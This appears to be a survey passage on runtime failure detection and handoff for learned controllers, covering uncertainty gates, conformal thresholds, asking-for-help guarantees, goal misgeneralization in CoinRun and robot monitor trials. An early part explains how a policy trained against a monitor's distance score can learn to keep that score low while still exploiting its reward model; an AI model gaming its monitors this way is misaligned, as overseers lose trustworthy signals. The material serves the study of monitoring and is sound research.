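A separate score can avoid this if its errors are different. Suppose the robot chooses among the 1,000 actions using score A, and a gate then checks the choice with score B. If their errors are independent, B is still correct on average for the chosen action. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, B is too low by 1.6 standard deviations on average, half as much as A. A separate gate on the same feature map may help little, since it is insensitive to the same directions. The errors are more likely to be independent if the gate uses different sensors or separately trained features.

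The same caution applies to monitoring. Miao and colleagues propose tracking the share of a language model's answers that are outliers in the bottleneck features, as a sign that the model is exploiting its reward model. This share is informative if training used only the predicted reward. If training also penalized the distance used to identify outliers, a low share may mean only that the model has learned to keep that distance small.

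*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compared a penalty with a separate safety filter on image-based control, using ensembles for both. The policy trained with the penalty was not reliably safe, especially in the harder setting, and the filter worked better. Without any penalty, the offline policy did nothing useful. However, a filter can override an action, while a high enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so the result does not show how much of the filter's advantage came from keeping it out of the policy's training.

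People can also optimize against a gate without putting it in the reward. If engineers train 20 equally safe controllers and deploy the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they select for an alarm count that is low by chance. If the errors in the counts are independent and normal, the chosen controller's count is too low by about 1.9 standard deviations on average.

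## From a score to a rule for stopping or asking for help

Besides an uncertainty score, a rule for stopping or asking for help needs a threshold, penalties for asking and for failing, and something safe to hand control to. This is true even if no policy has been trained against the score.

The safe response depends on the machine. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a car in fast traffic cannot. Operators also need time to respond. If an operator takes five seconds to look at the screen, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another 5 metres, so it has to stop first or raise the alarm early. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make a plan for responding to alerts part of a system's design. The plan covers what to do immediately, how to assess the alert and how to fix its cause.

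### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it carries on. Carrying on then costs p·C_fail on average, where C_fail is the cost of a failure, and deferring costs C_ask. The robot should defer when

p·C_fail > C_ask, or equivalently p > C_ask/C_fail.

If the penalty is 100 for a collision and 2 for calling an operator, the robot should call whenever p is above 2%. This assumes the operator never crashes. If the operator has a poor camera view and would crash 3% of the time, the expected penalty for calling is 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5, and the threshold rises to 5%.

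A novelty score can differ from p. For example, the robot crosses the new painted corridor safely but clips the familiar corner. Hodge and colleagues note that a car's network may fail to learn a traffic sign because of how its designers set up the training. A distance score could be low for that sign because it is familiar, even though p is high.

One can estimate p by recording how often the robot fails after an alarm, but the answer depends on how common failures are. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to make this explicit:

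P(failure | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Here π is the share of trips that fail, TPR is the share of failing trips that trigger an alarm, and FPR is the share of successful trips that do. For example, a gate might have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

- In building B, 1% of trips fail. An alarm then means a 15% chance of failure, and the robot should call.
- In building A, 0.1% of trips fail. An alarm means a 1.8% chance of failure, and the call costs slightly more than it saves.

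The score and the threshold are the same in both buildings, but the right decision is not.

### False alarms per step and per trip

A gate checks its score at every step, so small error rates add up. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance at 5% over the same 200 steps, the rate per step has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 0.026%.

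Successive steps are rarely independent, because the robot sees much the same corridor from one moment to the next. If the score changes only every 20 steps, a trip contains ten independent checks, and a 1% false-alarm rate per step gives a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm per trip. If the score stays constant for the whole trip, that chance is 1%. The average number of false-alarm steps is two per trip in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer trips.

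The chance of any false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the per-step false-alarm rates, so 0.025% per step is low enough no matter how the steps depend on each other. But when steps are strongly correlated, this rate is far too strict, and the high threshold it requires misses failures that a lower one would catch.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, ran into this problem with robots that learn from demonstrations. Their monitor, FIPER, applies random network distillation to the policy's image features and also measures the uncertainty in the policy's choice of action. It raises an alarm only if both scores are high. When they scored each step on its own, they got false alarms in most of the successful runs. Adding up the scores over a window of recent steps greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

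### Calibrating the threshold on successful runs

A designer can avoid the question of correlation by counting whole runs. Conformal calibration does this as follows:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these n maxima and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable false-alarm rate per run.

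With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that a new successful run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The new run's maximum then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how the steps within a run depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this method.

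The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their real-robot tasks, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing a 5% rate requires at least 19 runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction from n to n + 1 and so treats its detector's error rate as approximate. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a 5% target and one particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate typically lies between about 3% and 7%.

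A single threshold has to be above the highest score that a normal run reaches, so it can miss an abnormal score at a time when scores are usually low. Several detectors, including the one in *SAFE* (2025), use a threshold that varies over time. At each step, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin wide enough for the bound to cover the whole run. Using a separate quantile at each step instead brings back the problem of repeated checks. The table shows FIPER's results with all three kinds of threshold, averaged over five tasks and over targets from 1% to 10%.

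| Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's maximum | 13% | 59% |
| Varying over time, calibrated on whole runs | 16% | 72% |
| Separate quantile at each step | 35% | 91% |

FIPER's main results use the separate quantiles, which the bound does not cover. The other two thresholds also exceeded their targets, probably in part because the tests included altered conditions. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty score on the calibration runs, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

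Römer and colleagues point out that the bound does not limit missed failures. A monitor that always outputs zero never raises a false alarm, so it satisfies the bound, but it misses every failure.

Even the limit on false alarms can fail in new conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) is optimistic that the limit will hold, because its scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unseen tasks. But Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that thresholds from familiar runs sometimes flagged most runs on real robots in changed surroundings. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated thresholds on 14 splits of simulated tasks. On familiar tasks, the method based on each run's maximum met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of the splits, about what one should expect from a guarantee that holds only on average. On unseen tasks,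 it met the target in at most 21%.

Limiting missed failures requires labelled failures. Podolinsky and colleagues used them to train a failure detector, so its output is not a distance score. They then looked for thresholds that met limits on both false alarms and missed failures with 90% confidence. No threshold qualified on 4 to 7 of the 14 splits, depending on the target. On the remaining splits, both limits always held for familiar tasks. For unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held on 40% to 86% of these splits and the missed-failure limit on 57% to 90%. The comparison with the simpler method is somewhat unfair because it leaves out the splits where no threshold qualified. Still, when no threshold qualifies, a designer usefully learns before deployment that the data do not support the required error rates.

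Adding labelled failures did not make distance scores work on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues also scored each step by whether its features were closer, in Mahalanobis distance, to failed or to successful training steps. On a measure of early detection, this score got 71 on familiar tasks and 16 on tasks that required a new skill, while their trained detector got 68 and 39. Random alarms at the start of a run would get 20.

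### Asking a mentor when far from earlier answers

Conformal calibration depends on new runs resembling old ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead proves a guarantee for an agent that starts with no data and asks a mentor when its situation is unfamiliar.

At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows the action m(x) they would take, and the agent takes it. Let μ(x,a) be the probability that taking action a on input x causes no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes μ. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as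 T grows.

The proof relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the agent is at x and follows the mentor's advice for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.2 and a distance of 0.05, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

This assumption lets the cost rule use a novelty score. If L is 0.2, a collision costs 100 and a call costs 2, advice from a distance d adds an expected cost of at most 0.2 × d × 100, so the robot never needs to call for a distance below 0.1. This bound covers only the risk added to the mentor's own, and it requires a value for L, which nobody knows for a real robot. The algorithm does not use L.

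The algorithm maintains a weighted list of candidate policies and stores some of the mentor's answers. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor at random and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If this input is farther away than a radius ρ, the agent asks and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

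Because the search covers only inputs with the same answer, the agent also asks for help in a familiar state if it is about to take an action the mentor never took nearby. Most novelty scores for states would not detect this.

### The bounds on regret and queries

The random questions limit M, the number of steps on which the proposed action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the regret from each of those steps to Lρ. Total regret is therefore at most MLρ. Plaut and colleagues set ρ = T^(−2/(2n+1)), and M then grows roughly like T^(1/(2n+1)). Up to logarithmic factors, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

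These rates are encouraging for one input variable but poor for many. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps the agent asks for help on 10% of steps if n = 1 and on 72% if n = 10. With n = 10, halving the regret takes about two million times as many steps.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Without this condition, even with local generalization, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each by a coin flip, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, for example, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps guesses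 wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets. This misses part of the harm when actions are irreversible. If the robot falls into a stairwell where no action earns anything, the mentor would do no better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities, so advice from a nearby state can change the distribution over next states by at most L times the distance between the two states.

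Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total added risk in the catastrophe model is at most R, whatever the risks are, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. With a version of the same algorithm, both this shortfall and the number of queries grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. For n = 10 and a million steps, the agent still asks about 53% of the time. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from logged data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

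Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. An agent that learns from a careless operator may crash as often as the operator does.

### When the learned distance is wrong

Whether local generalization holds depends on how numbers represent the situation. The follow-up gives the example of a spot on an X-ray: if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm needs different treatment from one of 3 mm, although their sizes are almost equal. A better representation would place the two far apart. The algorithm needs correct nearest-neighbour distances in this representation, but not the representation itself.

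Feature collapse breaks this requirement. Carpet and wet floor both had the feature vector (3, 1), so the distance between them is zero, and the assumption requires advice for one to be exactly as safe on the other. If driving on at full speed is safe on carpet but causes a fall one time in ten on the wet floor, no value of L satisfies the inequality. The robot finds a stored answer at distance zero and doesn't ask, and the assumption no longer limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization the worst-case regret approaches one, even for a very simple class of mentor policies and random inputs, unless the agent keeps asking on a fixed share of steps.

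If the feature map shrinks distances by at most a fixed factor, the assumption still holds with a larger L. The bound for residual layers with spectral normalization gives such a factor, but with ten layers and a stretch limit of 0.5 per layer, the factor makes L and the regret bound about 1,000 times larger. The bound on shrinkage also helps only if local generalization held for the original inputs, which is doubtful for camera images.

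A fixed error in the computed distance does more damage as T grows. If the distance can be too small by 0.01, each mistake can add as much as L(ρ + 0.01) to the regret. The radius ρ shrinks with T but the 0.01 does not, so the bound on total regret keeps growing with the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on perfectly computed distances, and compare this to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

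## Simulated trials of handoff to an expert

In a simulator, researchers can replace the human operator with a second program and run thousands of handoffs at no risk. This program, the expert, is usually a policy trained under the conditions that the agent handles poorly. Researchers can then test whether the expert's help improves the result and whether the agent hands over control at the right moments.

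### A coin in an unexpected place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

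Such an agent still collects many coins by accident, because the coin often lies in its path. In a later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%. A fair return is therefore not evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent can notice the problem and ask for help. They trained a weak agent with the coin always at the end and an expert agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its uncertainty score passed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step.

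The researchers tried many thresholds for requesting help, rather than assigning a penalty to each request, and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked. A better uncertainty score gives a higher average reward for the same share of requests.

Five of the scores came from the agent's own outputs, such as the probability of its most likely action. The thresholds were percentiles of the scores in training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests on about 20% of steps in the changed levels, and other percentiles matched their request rates just as closely. The agent was therefore about as confident overall in the changed levels as in training, which suggests that these scores did not reflect the moved coin.

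### Deep SVDD: distance from a centre

Trinh and colleagues also tried a distance-aware score called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. It trains a network φ to map all the training inputs close to a fixed point c, by minimizing

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

plus a small penalty on the weights. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre:

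u(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

The network can map the training inputs close together by learning the features they share, and an input without those features should be mapped farther away. Scoring an input takes one pass through the network and requires no stored data.

This objective encourages feature collapse, because a network that outputs c for every input reduces the distance term to zero and gives every input a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues prove that such a solution exists if any hidden layer adds a constant, known as a bias term. They therefore remove these terms, avoid activation functions that can have the same effect, and set c to the network's average output on training data just before Deep SVDD training begins. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes other remedies, including a penalty that applies when the features in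 a batch vary too little. These measures guard against total collapse, but the network can still discard a particular detail, such as the coin.

Deep SVDD had mixed results on images. Ruff and colleagues trained it on one class of small photographs at a time and tested whether it could detect photographs from the other nine classes. The AUROC averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for birds to 0.76 for ships. Kernel density, a much older method, also averaged 0.65. Deep SVDD averaged 0.95 on handwritten digits.

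### Requests that came too late

In CoinRun, using any of the five output scores to decide when to ask for help worked better than letting the weak agent play alone, even with few requests, and there was no significant difference between the scores. But Trinh and colleagues found that the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Late help could still raise the reward because a player can walk back to the coin, but it would not prevent the harm to a delivery robot that has already fallen on a wet floor.

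The trials tested Deep SVDD on two kinds of input, the game image and the activations of the weak agent's second-to-last layer. It barely beat the output scores when given images, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels. It did clearly better with activations.

However, an agent that asked for help at random earned about as much reward as Deep SVDD and significantly more than the output scores. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread through the whole level. Suppose that passing the coin takes ten steps and the agent asks on 10% of steps. Random requests then give a 65% chance of at least one expert action near the coin, while an agent whose score triggers only at the end wall would get no expert actions there.

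Trinh and colleagues conclude that scores based on the agent's internal state trigger requests for help only after a mistake. Their observations support this for the output scores but not for Deep SVDD on activations, which triggered requests throughout the level. Those requests had no correlation with the appearance of the coin.

### Did the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the weak agent's features did not capture the coin at all. To investigate, they trained two policies directly on the changed levels to decide whether the weak agent or the expert should act at each step. One policy saw the game image, and the other saw only the weak agent's activations. Both earned far more reward than handoffs based on any of the scores, and more than the expert playing alone.

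| Input to the policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received images as input handed control to the expert when the coin appeared. The other policy did so near ledges, where the coin often lay, even when no coin was there.

This is good evidence for the explanation, since a policy with a strong incentive to use the coin did not do so. It isn't conclusive, because ledges may have been easier to learn. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect the coin from the activations.

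Earlier measurements by Langosco and colleagues mostly agree. They compared the value network's output on 950 images with and without a visible coin and found no discernible difference. But when they mapped which parts of the image affected the value most, the coin and the end wall both stood out to some extent. Their agents also missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. The agents may therefore have represented the coin, but too weakly to change their behaviour much or to trigger a request.

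Either way, this is feature collapse in a working agent. Training did not require the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so a score computed from its features could detect little.

### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments, made up of three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks with a simulated robot arm. The benchmark is called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". The test versions have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. The experts for the grids and games are policies trained on the test versions, and those for the robot arm are hand-written programs.

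At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent, called the novice, or the expert should act, so it also decides when the novice takes back control. The designer has to build this policy without access to the expert or the test version.

Each step the expert takes lowers the reward by αR̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step in the test version and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. If the expert earns 10 points in an episode of 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, 20 steps of help lower the reward by 2 points. With α = 1, leaving the whole episode to the expert earns about zero.

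Because the right penalty α varies, Danesh and colleagues measure the return at six values of α and use the area under the resulting curve. A method that is best by this measure may not be best at the penalty a particular designer faces. The measure also gives little weight to rare accidents, because a failure usually reduces the return only by the reward that the novice fails to earn.

### Choosing a threshold with a weakened novice

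The designer must choose a threshold without access to the expert or the test version. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the handoff on the training tasks. A weakened novice, which has had less training, stands in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. The designer keeps the threshold that works best in this simulation.

The weakened novice has to fail about as badly in training as the real novice will after the change. Danesh and colleagues accepted a weakened novice if it earned at most half the real novice's return on the training tasks and at most five times the real novice's return on the test tasks. Checking this requires some knowledge of how badly the real novice will do. They left out environments where they could not meet these conditions, so the simulated trials may work less well in other environments.

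The rehearsal seems poorly suited to setting thresholds for distance scores. The weakened novice fails because it lacks training, while the tasks are familiar, so the rehearsal is a poor guide to how high the score will be in new conditions. In practice, the choice of threshold mattered less than this suggests. When Danesh and colleagues took the best method in each environment and chose its threshold using the real test conditions, results hardly improved in most environments. CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

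### No overall winner

The trials compared 23 methods and tested more than 2,600 policies. The methods include simple rules such as always asking, five scores computed from the novice's outputs, and seven versions of Deep SVDD. Seven more are oracles, which learn by trial and error in the test version with the expert present. They show what is possible, but a designer could not use them before deployment.

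Excluding the oracles, no method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

The seven versions of Deep SVDD cover every combination of three inputs: the raw observation, the novice's hidden features and its action probabilities. The version using hidden features and action probabilities came close to the oracles in LavaGap, a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava, but a score from the novice's outputs did about as well. Output scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot-arm tasks.

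These results may underrate Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues used a software library's default settings for it. Also, in their main text the novice hands over control in unfamiliar states, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which means in familiar states. If the code follows the appendix, the poor results are not evidence against Deep SVDD.

Replacing the usable methods with oracles improved results substantially in 10 environments. The gap was clear in all five robot-arm tasks. In the box-packing task, the best usable method scored 0.73 and the weakest oracle 0.83. In the other four, the oracles' minimum lead ranged from 21% to 40%.

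The weakest oracle in the packing task saw only the novice's action probabilities. These probabilities therefore contained useful information that methods lost when they reduced the outputs to one number and compared it with a threshold. Danesh and colleagues conclude that such rules are too simple. However, the oracles had been trained in the test version, so part of their lead may come from that experience.

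In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that saw the raw observation did better than those that saw only the novice's features or outputs. As in CoinRun, the novice's features had often lost information relevant to deciding when to ask the expert for help.

### Fewer and longer handoffs

The best results for a single-model score come from a slightly different task, deciding when an expert should take over during training. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) uses random network distillation (RND) to make this decision for an agent that learns by imitating the expert's actions. The expert takes over when the RND novelty score exceeds twice its average on the training data, and gives control back only after the score has stayed below that threshold for a set number of steps.

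The table compares this method with one that uses both an ensemble's disagreement and the difference between the agent's and the expert's actions. A program played the expert, and the figures are averages over eight runs.

| Task | Result, RND | Result, ensemble | Handoffs, RND | Handoffs, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car race (laps completed) | 94% | 95% | 368 | 2,785 |
| Half-cheetah (return) | 2,490 | 2,489 | 708 | 1,452 |
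| Maze (goals reached) | 72% | 63% | 1,214 | 2,871 |

RND used far fewer handoffs than the ensemble method and performed as well or better, except in the car race, where the ensemble method performed very slightly better. But the score is not the only reason for the fewer handoffs, because the rule that keeps the expert in control for a minimum time also reduces them. And since the purpose was to collect useful training data, a missed request only meant that the agent lost a chance to learn from the expert, while a deployed robot that missed one could cause an accident.

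In a small test with a human driver, using the novelty score led to about the same driving performance as having the driver watch constantly and decide when to step in. Using the score took much less of the driver's time, partly because the simulator could run faster than real time between requests.

### When the expert is worse than assumed

Most of these experts were well suited to the test conditions. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) studied imperfect experts in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*. Their experts were conventional controllers for a simulated aircraft, a set of water tanks, a glass furnace and a running robot. The learner consulted the expert during training, so these are not trials of handoff after deployment. Ensembles of value networks produce the scores used to choose between the learner's action and the expert's.

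They compared five methods built on the same learning algorithm, with 50 or 100 runs for each method and task. Three kinds of failure stood out:

- **Stale estimates.** One method, IBRL, always takes whichever action has the higher estimated value. Where the expert usually wins, the learner gathers no fresh data about its own actions. On the water tanks, IBRL ended slightly below a learner with no expert, at 239 against 243.
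- **Corrections that are too small.** Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the expert's action. The aircraft's controller was poor at following a circle, and the correction could not make up for this. The return was 3,211, while the other four methods all exceeded 9,000.
- **Bad early data.** One version of a method called JSRL lets the expert act alone at the start of training and never consults it again. It had the highest return on the aircraft with the normal controller, 9,651, but did very badly when the controller was poorly tuned.

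In the test with the poorly tuned aircraft controller, this version of JSRL had a return of −6,590, while EDGE, Berthelot and colleagues' method, had a return of −4,745. EDGE chooses at random between the two actions, favouring the one with the higher pessimistic value. With the normal controller, in a separate set of runs of the same length, EDGE's return was about 6,230. The worse expert therefore lowered EDGE's return by about 11,000, six times the gap between the two methods.

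Berthelot and colleagues also varied how EDGE uses its ensemble on the aircraft task. When the gate always took the higher-scoring action, penalizing the ensemble's disagreement raised the return from 2,293 to 5,468. When the gate chose at random in the usual way, the learner regularly got a turn, and the penalty raised the return only from 6,109 to 6,230, which could be chance.

EDGE at least compares the estimated values of the expert's action and the agent's. A gate based only on distance hands control to the expert whenever a state is unfamiliar to the agent, even if the expert has never seen such a state either.

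### What the simulators leave out

In the CoinRun and YRC-Bench trials, the expert acts on the same step as the request, whereas a person needs time to respond. Leaving out this delay matters most where mistakes are sudden. In LavaGap, where Deep SVDD did well, one step into the lava is fatal, so even a short delay could remove the benefit of asking. Researchers could measure this effect by adding delays of different lengths to the existing benchmarks.

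The handover is also unrealistically safe. A program can take over a game character in mid-jump, but a person who takes over a car mid-turn first has to work out what is happening. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in complex real-time settings, and suggest alerting the expert in advance. The return in YRC-Bench includes a penalty for each step of help but none for each switch, so 20 separate one-step handoffs reduce the return by the same amount as one handoff of 20 steps. Danesh and colleagues note that simulated experts may not reproduce the variability and biases of human operators.

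Finally, the researchers chose the changes in advance, and most of the experts had trained on them. Designers who can foresee a change may not need a gate for it, because they can train the agent on it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. A gate is most valuable for changes that nobody foresaw, but researchers cannot simulate those changes or train an expert on them.

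## Trials on robots and in driving

Trials on real machines include problems that most simulated handoffs leave out, such as late sensor readings, imperfect motors and fallbacks that don't work. Richter and Roy (2017) ran an early trial with a camera-guided robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. They measured novelty by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on familiar images. When the error was high, the robot switched from its neural network to a more cautious controller. In familiar kinds of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than with the cautious controller alone.

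In this design, a false alarm only slows the robot down for a while. Even if false alarms covered a fifth of a familiar route, the robot's average speed would be 36% higher than the cautious controller's. But a missed alarm is as dangerous as it would be in any other design.

Few later trials use the alarm to control the machine. Most only measure detection, by comparing the alarms with what happened in each run. A monitor can predict every failure and still prevent few of them, so detection results are weaker evidence than results from trials in which the alarm controls the machine.

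### Scores for robot arms

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failure on robot arms that had learned from demonstrations. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, fits the scores to successful demonstrations and sets most of the alarm thresholds by conformal calibration on successful runs. It uses no examples of failure. The alarms did not stop the robot or trigger a fallback.

Four of the scores are the most relevant here:

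- logpZO trains a network to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.
- Random network distillation (RND) scores the observation together with the planned actions.
- PCA-kmeans compresses the policy's own features, groups the training data into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.
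- STAC, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), samples many plans at each step and measures how much they differ from the plans made a moment earlier.

None of these is an ensemble. In simulation, the arms performed four tasks, such as putting a nut on a peg, under normal conditions and after a camera moved up 10 centimetres mid-run. In the hardware trials, a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, sometimes with a towel that was crumpled or a new colour. The table shows how often each score ranked among the best on two measures of accuracy.

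| Score | Simulation, top three (of 16) | Simulation, best | Hardware, top three (of 12) | Hardware, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | – | – |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

PCA-kmeans is the most similar of these to the feature distances in earlier sections, and it clearly lagged in simulation. The gap was smaller on hardware, but those results are less certain because they come from 20 or 50 test runs per setting, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 in the main simulations, and from thresholds based on at most 30 successful runs. The comparison doesn't show why PCA-kmeans did worse. Possible reasons are that nothing in the method prevents feature collapse and that 64 cluster centres are a crude summary of the data.

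Even the best scores misclassified many runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures use the best score in each setting, which nobody would know in advance. If 10% of runs fail, as in the nut task, and a monitor is right 76% of the time on both failures and successes, only 26% of its alarms would come from runs that fail.

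Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the camera images. They left out ensembles because of the computation they require, so the trial doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a single network.

### Humanoids under a strict false-alarm limit

A humanoid that stops or drops to the ground at every false alarm is of little use. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, therefore compared detectors at a limit of one false alarm in 200 normal episodes. Their detector is a single recurrent network that reads the robot's joint and motion sensors 50 times a second. It learned from simulated normal behaviour to reconstruct each reading, giving a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score for a reading x is, up to a constant,

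(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

A reading that normally varies a lot must therefore deviate further before it triggers an alarm. The score measures distance from a prediction, not from the training data. For walking, the network instead predicts the next reading from the previous reading and action. This also lets it detect changes in how the robot responds to commands.

In simulation, RAPT detected 75% of injected faults at the false-alarm limit. LSTM-VAE, a recurrent autoencoder, detected 32%, and Deep SVDD, which scores distance from a fixed centre, detected 14%. The gap was smaller in AUROC (0.92 for RAPT, 0.77 for LSTM-VAE and 0.67 for Deep SVDD) because AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones far too high for practical use. Checking every sensor channel separately made the largest difference in RAPT's ablation, since averaging over the whole body can hide a fault in one wrist.

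Munn and colleagues then ran 78 trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Of these trials, 63 included a disturbance such as a push, an extra load, a delay or a motor fault. They set the thresholds using three normal one-minute runs. The range check in the table raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal bounds.

| Detector | Disturbed runs detected (of 63) | Normal runs flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
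| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |

Deep SVDD flagged a larger share of the normal runs than of the disturbed ones. Run length may explain part of this, because normal runs lasted up to ten minutes while many disturbed runs ended early for safety, so a detector had more chances to raise an alarm in the normal runs. RAPT's one false alarm also came in a ten-minute run.

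RAPT's lead over the other detectors is large enough to be convincing, but 15 normal runs can't confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 600 normal runs in a row without an alarm. RAPT can also trigger a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement, but the hardware results cover only detections, so they don't show how often these responses prevented damage.

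### When novelty and failure come apart

The two trials use different definitions of a correct alarm. Munn and colleagues count every disturbed run as one to detect, even if the robot could have carried the extra load safely. Xu and colleagues count only runs in which the task failed, so an alarm during a slow, jerky but successful towel fold counts as false. They suggest that some of these poor successes should perhaps count as failures. A designer has to choose a definition before comparing detection rates, because the same alarm can be correct under one and false under the other.

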